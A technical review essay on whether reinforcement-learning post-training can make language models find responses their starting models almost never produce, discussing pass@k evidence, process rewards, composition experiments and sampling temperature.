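Different beginnings can also lead to the same situation. Twenty digits can be entered into a Sudoku grid in about 2 × 10^18 orders, all of which produce the same grid. A model that reads its full history of moves has to learn that these histories are equivalent. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) propose giving the model the current grid instead. The grid is a Markov state, which means it contains everything about the past that matters for future decisions.

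Qwen3-4B was first trained on example solutions and then with GRPO, using a reward only for solving the puzzle. The puzzles were Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. The table shows pass@128 before and after GRPO.

| Model input | Sokoban, before | Sokoban, after | Futoshiki, before | Futoshiki, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
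| Past moves | 22% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Past moves and boards, with current board | 61% | 67% | 20% | 55% |
| Current board only | 28% | 81% | 11% | 85% |

With the current board as input, training greatly increased pass@128, which is stronger evidence of discovery than a higher average score would be. On Sudoku, before GRPO, pass@128 was already close to 100% for all three inputs.

The gains depended on favourable conditions. The puzzle environment supplied the true board during training, and a second model predicted it at test time. Yuan and Xie also prevented the model from reasoning in text before each move, because it tended to work out future boards when it did, so it is unclear how much an explicit board would help a model that is allowed to reason in text.

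Their simplest example suggests that compact states help an agent learn from a success more than they help it find the first one. The agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and a mistake returns it to the start. A small network that received the current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one that received the history of actions failed even after 800,000. But random play would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 800,000 steps gave ample opportunity to reach the goal by chance. An essay may also have no compact state, since almost any earlier sentence can matter to what follows.

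Yuan and Xie also tested feedback on every move. A rule-based solver calculated how much each move helped or hurt, and the model trained on those values. With only past moves as input, Qwen3-4B solved Futoshiki puzzles 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the reward came at the end. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse with feedback on every move, at 44.1% against 61.3%, but these runs left out the initial training on examples. The feedback was available because the solver could already solve the puzzles.

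### Learning to judge a beginning

Where no solver exists, developers can try to train a judge of partial responses on outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcome rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from process rewards as responses get longer. The result assumes that the data cover good responses, but here they don't cover y*. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu add that a learned reward model doesn't remove their barrier, because the learner may still have to query that model exponentially many times to find the correct response.

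Jia and colleagues also show how to obtain a process reward by continuing partial responses and checking the results. A step's reward is then its advantage, the amount by which it raises the average final reward when a given policy writes the rest. In the 20-token example, the starting model succeeds once in 10^19 attempts after a correct first token and never after a wrong one, so no practical number of continuations would reveal the difference. After 17 correct tokens it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, often enough to measure, but the learner first has to produce those 17 tokens.

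A checker's errors also accumulate across tokens. Suppose the checker in the 20-token example gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Nine in ten candidates are wrong, so half of the tokens it accepts are wrong, and only about one completed response in a million is correct. Taking a majority vote of five independent verdicts on each candidate raises the share of correct responses to about 22%. Repeated verdicts don't help if they all contain the same mistake.

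*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies such errors for a judge that estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's continuations. If the estimates are exact, weighting each candidate token by its estimate produces π* exactly, and the computation required depends on token-level coverage. But in one of the paper's examples, every estimate arrives one token late, so the sampler has no guidance on the current token and its output is no better than the starting model's.

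Rohatgi and colleagues let the sampler erase tokens as well as add them, so it can still remove a bad token even if the error is detected late. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, this backtracking keeps accuracy from falling as responses get longer. The method requires useful estimates to begin with, so it doesn't solve the problem of learning to judge a partial response that the starting model almost never completes.

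Ordinary reward models are unreliable at evaluating the beginning of a response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested them on pairs of responses. They picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time when given both in full, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given just the first halves. Training them to predict the final score from every partial response raised accuracy on first halves to as much as 88.9%, so first halves often contain enough information to predict which response will be better. But this prediction depends on how responses in the training data usually continue, and those data may contain no good continuation of an unusual opening.

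Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people choose between unfinished sequences partly by what they expect to happen next. Someone comparing two chess positions, for example, considers who is likely to win from each. Someone comparing two openings of an essay has to make a similar forecast, and may prefer the more polished opening even if the other leads to a better argument.

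*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), however, followed annotators' reading with a mouse-tracking interface and found that they tended to skip the later parts of responses, especially of responses they rejected. Annotators evidently feel able to reject many responses early. They may be wrong to do so, since a response with a weak opening and an excellent ending would lose if nobody read to the end.

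Some developers judge parts of a response alongside the finished result. *R2-Write* (2026) applies process rewards to open-ended writing by judging the passages in which a model criticises and revises its draft. One criterion is whether the final answer makes the proposed revision, so the judge needs the finished text. *PRPO* (2026) combines step scores with outcome rewards because training on step scores alone can collapse.

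People can't usefully judge single tokens, so each step has to be longer, but a longer step may require the model to make several unlikely choices at once. If y* depends on three choices with a probability of 1% each, the search takes about 300 tries when the judge can recognise each correct choice as it is made. It takes about 10,100 when the judge can't recognise a promising beginning until the first two choices are in place, and about a million when only the finished response makes sense to the judge.

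## Whether training finds what the starting model almost never says

If the theory is right, training on finished answers should rarely find a response like y*. Researchers have tested this in real models mainly on problems with checkable answers, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Checking takes little compute, so researchers can also draw thousands of responses from the starting model and see whether it could already solve the problems that training seems to have taught it to solve.

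### Solving a problem at least once in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, which averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over a set of problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. At large k it depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve, however rarely.

Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the starting model solves 5% on average. At k = 128, the starting model solves 99.9% on average, while the trained model still solves 60%.

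Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model of 8 billion, with versions other groups had trained using GRPO. The trained models did better at small k on every set of mathematics problems, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest starting model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared on programming problems and visual puzzles. In the team's own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

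Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without giving it new ways to reason. Pass@k is weaker evidence for this if the starting model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 99.97% chance of producing the right one within 8,192 attempts. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer reached by valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of the six clear cases did. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident.

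A model that fails all k attempts may still have a very small chance of success. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives that, with 95% confidence, the success rate is at most about 3/k. The exact limit is slightly lower when k is small.

| Attempts, all wrong | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

The one-in-a-million response y* has less than a 1% chance of turning up in 8,192 attempts, so even the largest of these tests can't distinguish it from a response with zero probability. Yue and colleagues point out that if the number of attempts k were astronomically large, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so the question of what a model can reach only makes sense for a stated sampling budget.

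Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over the text's tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the starting model, similar to that of responses the starting model tends to write. But the average can hide a few unlikely choices that make the whole response rare. In a response of 1,000 tokens, three choices with a probability of 1% each make the response a million times less likely than if those choices were certain, while raising its perplexity by only 1.4%.

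Some apparent discoveries are answers that the starting model already gave fairly often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right after training but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time on average.

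### Problems gained and problems lost

When a model improves on some problems and gets worse on others, its average score can hide the gains. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted the problems by which model solved them, drawing up to 8,192 responses per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in most other subjects. The table shows their totals for five trained models.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
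|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are noise. A problem that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of counting as solved, so two sets of samples from the same unchanged model would also show gains and losses. Those should roughly balance, though, and 48 gains against 175 losses is much too lopsided to be noise alone. The difference between 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance.

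Some of the other losses could be problems that the starting model solved by lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues found that trained models give a narrower range of final answers, which makes them less likely to hit a right one by accident. But ProRL also lost 42 problems and gained 19 on the three programming benchmarks, where a correct program is hard to guess.

The categories also hide some large improvements. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 4,000 attempts to nearly every attempt, the problem may well still count as "solved by both". The totals measure changes in which problems a model can solve at least once within a given sampling budget, not how much training can raise the probability of a rare response that the starting model already produces within that budget.

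ProRL is the most interesting case because its developers trained it for an unusually long time to widen the range of responses it could find. Four of the seven researchers who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* had also worked on ProRL. Its training used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the penalty capped how much more likely any response could become between resets, but not over the whole run.

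Two aspects of ProRL's training history complicate any claim that it discovered new solutions. Its starting model had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. ProRL was also trained on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, where it learned the answer format, and its developers used results on this collection as evidence that it could solve a wider range of problems. The starting model often lost marks over format alone, for example by writing "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only the right-hand side. Wu and colleagues corrected for this and got results that differed from those ProRL's developers had reported. Some gains remained, including on a harder version of graph colouring, but on other puzzles, such as counting animals' legs, the starting model solved more. The table leaves out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, so its 48 gains understate what ProRL learned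 on tasks close to its training.

Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that training cannot make a practically invisible response reachable. Under their bound, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the number of tokens and K the number of updates. The proof treats any finite factor as negligible by letting the starting probability go to zero, an assumption that real training doesn't satisfy. With a step size of 0.0001, 100 tokens and 1,000 updates, the bound allows a factor of about 485 million, which would be more than enough to make y* common.

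### Why training loses solutions

All the problems share the same weights, so learning one solution changes the probability of others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measure this effect. After a small update on response y to problem x, the change in another response's log-probability is approximately

η · A · ⟨∇ log π(y | x), ∇ log π(y′ | x′)⟩

Here A is positive if y did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The last factor compares the weight changes that would make each response more likely. If the two changes point in similar directions, reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely, but if they oppose each other, it makes y′ less likely.

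In their experiments, updates on one problem increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written for other problems. After about 300 updates, pass@256 fell below its starting value. Most of the learning signal came from problems the model often solved, and the strategies that worked on them spread to problems where they didn't work. Once the model stops producing correct solutions to a hard problem, nothing in the training data raises their probability again.

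A KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Yue and colleagues added one with a small weight and found similar accuracy but a much lower pass@128 than without it. Nguyen and colleagues, however, improved pass@k throughout training by using only problems with a low success rate and adding a forward KL penalty, which discourages the policy from dropping the starting model's responses.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar divide within individual problems. Training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, but can do harm when the correct answer appears in only a minority of its responses. Measuring accuracy alone would miss that harm, and the paper recommends also reporting which problems the starting model solved but the trained model no longer solves.

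### Evidence that training can extend reach

The strongest contrary evidence comes from changing which problems the model is trained on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 may come from too much training on easy problems, so it doesn't show that the model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1) with respect to p. For k = 256, the slope is about 198 when p is 0.1% and almost zero when p is one in eight. Further training on a problem the model already solves once in eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it can make the model worse at other problems because they share the same weights.

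Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. Selecting problems by difficulty is a simple form of curriculum, but it supplies no outside solutions. The result shows that reinforcement learning need not lower pass@256.

This is weaker evidence that training can find something like y*. The starting model has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time, so the selected problems include many that are only moderately hard. The paper also follows problems that the starting model failed in 256 attempts and finds that a fair number become solvable during training. To show an effect of training, these new successes must outnumber those from a second set of 256 attempts by the starting model. A problem with a 0.2% success rate has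 a 40% chance of being solved in that second set.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model first imitated worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved accuracy and did little for pass@k at larger k. The paper suggests that imitation had already shown the model the solutions, so reinforcement learning had less to find. This is plausible, but 32 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 9%, so the result doesn't show that the solutions were rare before training.

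Other reports that training extends what a model can produce, such as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), depend on guidance from a stronger model, so they don't test what a model can find by itself.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "sharpening". It can mean making a model more confident in whatever it already tends to write, or moving probability towards correct responses that the model already writes, as the formula for π* does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the first meaning with power sampling, which makes likely responses still likelier without checking whether they are correct. Power sampling didn't consistently reproduce the gains from training on AIME, but it doesn't test the second meaning.

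In the same paper, the starting model writes most of each response and the trained model chooses a small share of the tokens. This mixture had a higher pass@256 than the trained model alone. This fits the idea that much of training's benefit comes from a few token choices, and that training also makes many unnecessary changes. On AIME, for instance, the trained model opened nearly every response with the same phrase.

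### Setting the starting probability before training

Most of these studies use whatever starting probabilities the model has. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) deliberately change those probabilities, which comes much closer to directly testing whether a model can learn a rare response.

They chose a target that is easy to recognise, the film line about life being like a box of chocolates. They prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models. They left the first unmodified. They fine-tuned the second on film quotes, 20% of which were the target, which raised the target's probability. They trained the third to make the target less likely, until it stopped appearing. Then they gave all three the same reinforcement learning, with a positive reward only if the response contained the exact line. Each pair of figures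 in the table shows the share of 10,000 responses that contained the target before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
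| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

All five versions that started at 0.00% stayed there, and every version that started above 3% ended above 90%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made almost no progress for about 40 updates and then learned quickly, as one would expect if enough successes must accumulate first. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10.0%, a 21-fold gain, although Clay and colleagues write that it failed entirely. At starting rates near 0.48%, the outcome probably depends on how long training runs and how many responses are sampled.

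Qwen2-7B gives the clearest comparison, because the same model with the same reward learned the line almost perfectly when it started at a rate of 3.52%, but never learned it after the researchers had suppressed it. However, besides making the response rare, suppression may change the weights in a way that makes it harder to relearn. The true rate behind 0.00% in 10,000 responses could also be one in 100,000 or far lower. The experiment has no known starting rates between zero and 0.31%, so it shows that training fails somewhere in that range, but not where.

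Clay and colleagues repeated the design with a single AIME problem, which asks how many whole-number solutions an equation has within certain limits. The answer is 117. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they drew 128 responses for each figure. This time they also tried a graded reward that gave partial credit for steps towards the solution.

| Reinforcement learning | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
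|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| Reward for the right answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| Graded reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

The unmodified model began near 4%, about where Qwen2-7B had begun with the film quote, but it reached only 10% when rewarded solely for the right answer. So the starting probability alone doesn't determine the result. Each success with a film quote reinforces the same tokens because the string is always the same, whereas solutions to a mathematics problem vary, so one success may do less to make the next more likely.

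### What the graded reward could and couldn't do

The graded reward raised the unmodified model's success rate from 3.92% to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only selects among answers the starting model could already give. They write that a good enough graded reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces.

The result shows how much a better reward can help, but it doesn't support that stronger claim. With a 3.92% success rate per attempt, the starting model would have a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as solvable before training. The graded reward made an uncommon answer reliable. Rewarding only right answers had failed to do this in the same experiment.

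For the film quote, the graded reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the target. The reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the edit distance and n is the number of characters in the longer text. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the exact-match reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.71%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. In principle, a model can improve its edit distance without ever having written the quote. But unrelated sentences are all roughly the same distance from it, so the score probably provides little guidance until a response shares some of its words.

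The suppressed model in the mathematics experiment shows that a graded reward can bring a model close to the correct answer without getting it there. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the correct answer, which the model never gave. A response could earn 0.6 by completing all five steps on the judge's list, or by answering 118, the result of counting one solution twice. The researchers had trained this model to avoid the correct answer, 117, and partial credit for earlier steps did nothing to reverse that training.

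The reward also contained a great deal of outside knowledge. The judge was a language model with 32 billion parameters, and Clay and colleagues gave it a list of steps written for this one problem. They weighted later steps more heavily and deducted points for repetition. They report that the successful model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one used in fine-tuning. But nobody could write such a list for an unsolved problem with the same confidence.

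Some improvements need no information from the reward. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained two models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at mathematics after training on 100 mathematics prompts, while OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. Their explanation is that repeated training on a few prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if that is usually right. A random reward can't indicate which answers are correct, so Qwen's improvement must have come from what it had already learned. A rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of discovery unless the experiment includes a random-reward control.

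### Combining steps the model already knows

A model may almost never produce a complete solution even though it can carry out every step. If training can join the steps, a low starting probability for the whole solution matters less. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests whether it can, using two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. The test problems require two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

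Qu taught three small models F alone or both operations separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All of them then received the same GRPO training, which gave a reward only when every step was correct. The table shows pass@64 on new problems before and after GRPO.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
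| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models couldn't learn to combine them through GRPO. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to produce occasional successes, and GRPO then improved both pass@1 and pass@64. GRPO needed some complete solutions to learn from, even when the models already knew both operations.

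Gemma only looks like an exception, because the starting model could already combine the operations, though very rarely. Gemma went from no successes on the test problems to 50% without seeing an example of a combination. But Qu found that, before GRPO began, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If each of those six had one success, that is about one in 21,000 samples. At that rate, the 9,600 samples drawn for the test problems, 64 per problem, had a 64% chance of containing no success.

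This is perhaps the clearest example of training making a very rare kind of success common. GRPO trained the model on many problems, so the model didn't need to succeed repeatedly on any one of them. Once it had learned from a few successes how to combine the operations, it could apply the method to problems it had never solved.

Rare successes that went unnoticed may also help explain why two experiments on composition disagree. Qu describes an earlier experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models learned individual functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to combine them and to use that skill in new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of arithmetic problems and found that reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the model had first seen two-part examples, in which case it extended composition to longer chains. Unnoticed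 successes in only one of the experiments would produce this difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways. In all of these experiments, the researchers had taught the models the separate steps beforehand.

Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often a model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step when told which one to do. A further test gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes. A large improvement over starting from scratch suggests that the model struggles to choose and connect the steps, not to carry them out. But testing steps separately can mislead, because the models that learned G only from combinations almost always failed when asked to apply G alone, yet used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu concedes that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the steps improves predictions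 beyond measuring complete solutions alone.

### New to people or improbable for the model

A response can be new to people but probable for the model, or familiar to people but improbable for the model. The film quote was familiar to millions of people but absent from 10,000 responses by Qwen3-8B. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) avoids confusing the two by defining reach relative to the model. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation brings other behaviours within reach.

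许 reports that OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation shows that a model can produce a result that is new to people, but we can't tell from it alone how improbable the proof was for the model before training, or how much search and checking contributed.

### From checkable answers to preferences

Preference learning also requires drawing a response before judging it, and shared weights may still make other good responses less likely. But the model can learn more before its first complete success, because a person comparing two wrong proofs can still prefer the one with the better idea, and a reward model can give them different scores.

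Those scores may lead training towards a rare response whose good features are each valuable on their own, such as an explanation with clear definitions, relevant examples and careful qualifications. But they may steer it away from a response that looks unpromising until it is complete.

Clay and colleagues' graded rewards were also better guides than most reward models can be, because the researchers knew the target. Edit distance measured closeness to one exact sentence, and the mathematics judge had a list of correct steps. A reward model is trained only on what people preferred in earlier comparisons. Even an accurate measure of closeness can favour near misses. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that started with a raised probability of producing the exact quote did so less often with edit distance than with the exact-match reward.

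It is also harder to tell whether preference training has found anything. Researchers could adapt pass@k by asking whether a judge prefers any of k responses to a fixed, very good response. But a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model will prefer a response that is worse by one unit of reward 27% of the time. If ten such responses are each judged once, at least one will appear to win 96% of the time. For large k, nearly every model would pass. Researchers would have to collect repeated judgements of each apparent success, so a test that takes almost no effort with an automatic checker could require many thousands of human labels.

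## Raising the temperature or changing the prompt

Developers can change which responses appear without training the model, by altering either how the sampler turns the network's scores into tokens or the prompt. Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied candidates, but it rarely helps much with a response like y*. Changing the prompt can help far more, though its effect is harder to predict.

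### Temperature and truncation

The network gives each token v a score z_v, and the sampler divides every score by the temperature τ before applying the softmax:

p_τ(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ exp(z_u/τ)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Sampling at temperature τ amounts to raising each token's ordinary probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the results add up to one. At τ = 2, a token that was 100 times less likely than another becomes only 10 times less likely. The gaps widen when τ is below 1, and as τ approaches zero the sampler always picks the most likely token.

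At any temperature above zero, every token keeps a positive probability, so changing the temperature does not change the support. The support shrinks when the sampler discards tokens, as top-p, top-k and min-p sampling do. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and min-p keeps those with at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so it can't bring back a token that top-k excludes, such as the sixth-ranked token under the top-5 rule of the Gemma experiment. Raising the temperature can bring back tokens that top-p or min-p excludes, if the sampler applies the temperature first. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and min-p requires 5% of the leading probability. At τ = 1, the third token has only 0.11% of the leading probability, but it passes once τ reaches about 2.3.

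### One rare token among 99 routine ones

Suppose a 100-token response is correct only if every token is right. At one position, the right token is the third token in that distribution, with a probability of 0.1%. At each of the other 99 positions, the right token has a probability of 99%, and 100 wrong tokens share the remaining 1% equally.

| Temperature | Rare token | All 99 routine tokens | Whole response |
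|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.1% | 37% | 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| 1.2 throughout | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 2 throughout | 2.4% | 1.2 × 10^-30 | 3 × 10^-32 |
| 2 at the rare token, 1 elsewhere | 2.4% | 37% | 0.9% |
| 2 at the rare token, 0.5 elsewhere | 2.4% | 99.99% | 2.4% |

At temperature τ = 2, the rare token becomes 24 times as likely. But the 100 wrong tokens at each routine position also become more likely, which lowers the probability of the right token there from 99% to about 50%. The response needs the right token at 99 such positions, so it becomes much less likely overall.

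There is a simple test for whether a slightly higher temperature would help. The slope of log p_τ(v) with respect to 1/τ is z_v minus the average score of a sampled token. Adding this up over the response shows that a small increase from τ = 1 makes the response more likely only if

−log π(y | x) > Σ H_t

Here H_t is the entropy at position t, the average of −log p over the possible next tokens. It measures how widely the model spreads probability across those tokens. In the example, the left side is 7.9 and the right side is 10.4, so even a small increase in temperature makes the response less likely. The best single temperature is about 0.97, and it makes the response only 4% more likely. With 71 routine tokens or fewer, a slight increase would have made the response more likely.

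Where the sampler adds randomness therefore matters more than how much it adds. If y* requires picking a 1% token over a 99% token at three positions, a temperature of 2 at only those positions raises its probability from one in a million to about one in 1,300. But nobody knows beforehand which positions those are.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports two tests that fit this account. In one, Llama-3.1 8B chose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which paid out most often. In 90% of runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, it never pressed the best button in the second half of the session. At 1.5 this never happened, and the model pressed the best button about two-thirds of the time. In TextWorld, a set of text games about finding and preparing ingredients, the same model scored 39.4% at a temperature of 0, 14.3% at 1 and 0% at 1.5. Choosing a button takes very little text,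 while a useful game command needs several correct words in a row and a game needs many such commands. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Gurjar and colleagues did observe more invalid and incoherent commands at higher temperatures.

### One temperature or several

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how a model's chance of solving a question depends on temperature. They tested four models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on questions about programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe about each other. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 responses at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2.

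For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. If the model's most likely answer was right, the success rate was 100% at temperature zero and fell as temperature rose. Otherwise, it was 0% at temperature zero, rose to a peak and then fell, as one would expect if some randomness is needed at a few tokens and harmful at the rest.

A model does best on different questions at different temperatures, so sampling at several temperatures might solve more questions than sampling at any one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples per problem at one temperature solved no additional problems, while spreading samples over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 (6.67%). However, high temperatures also make the final answers more varied, so a single correct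 answer among thousands of samples could be a lucky guess.

Orly and colleagues calculated the best mixture of temperatures for each sampling budget K. For at least some budgets, it beat any given fixed temperature by about 10%, but most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to K. Spreading samples evenly over the whole temperature range did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical. *CarBoN* (2025) likewise found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, and that harder problems need higher temperatures.

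Mixing temperatures gains little, as an example with two equally hard questions shows. Suppose each question has a small success rate P_E at its own best temperature and a rate near zero at the other's. Splitting K attempts between the two temperatures gives each question K/2 useful attempts, so each stays unsolved with probability about exp(−P_E · K/2). A compromise temperature with success rate P_C on both questions leaves each unsolved with probability about exp(−P_C · K). The mixture is better only if P_E is more than twice P_C. In the data, questions of similar difficulty often shared a temperature that gave each at least half its best success rate, and this overlap shrank only slowly as the questions got harder.

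This result is discouraging for exploration. If a shared temperature already gives a question half its best success rate, choosing the temperature perfectly can at most double that rate, whereas y* needs to become many thousands of times more likely. The experiment can't rule out larger gains on questions that no temperature solved. A response with a one-in-a-million probability at every temperature would have a 6% chance of appearing among 57,000 samples, the most that 38 temperatures typically provided.

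### Hotter sampling during training

During training, the model learns from the responses it samples, so changing the temperature could have lasting effects. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a higher temperature yields correct responses to problems that a model otherwise always fails, in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They drew 16 responses to each of about 2,000 mathematics problems from three models already trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems with no correct response and the share with only correct ones.

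| Trained model | All wrong, τ = 1.0 | All wrong, τ = 1.2 | All correct, τ = 1.0 | All correct, τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.6% | 44.0% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% | 33.2% | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.0% | 15.2% | 74.8% | 34.8% |

The paper describes the effect on total failures as much smaller than the effect on total successes, but it was still in the wrong direction. The share of problems with no correct response rose for every model and more than doubled for the largest. Hotter sampling may have rescued some problems, but it turned more into total failures. Sixteen wrong responses are consistent with a success rate as high as 17%, so this test provides little evidence about rare solutions. With a much larger budget, a higher temperature might be better for finding them.

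The same team then used temperature for a different purpose. Their method raises it only on problems the model has solved in every attempt, so that some errors appear and the rewards differ again. This gets more learning out of problems the model can already solve, but does not address the ones it fails. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 42.8% for the 7B model.

Other researchers vary the temperature within a response. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, start hot and cool down, because the opening tokens tend to fix the approach and later ones fill in details. The temperature at token t is

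τ_t = max{1 + τ_max − exp(t/d), τ_min}

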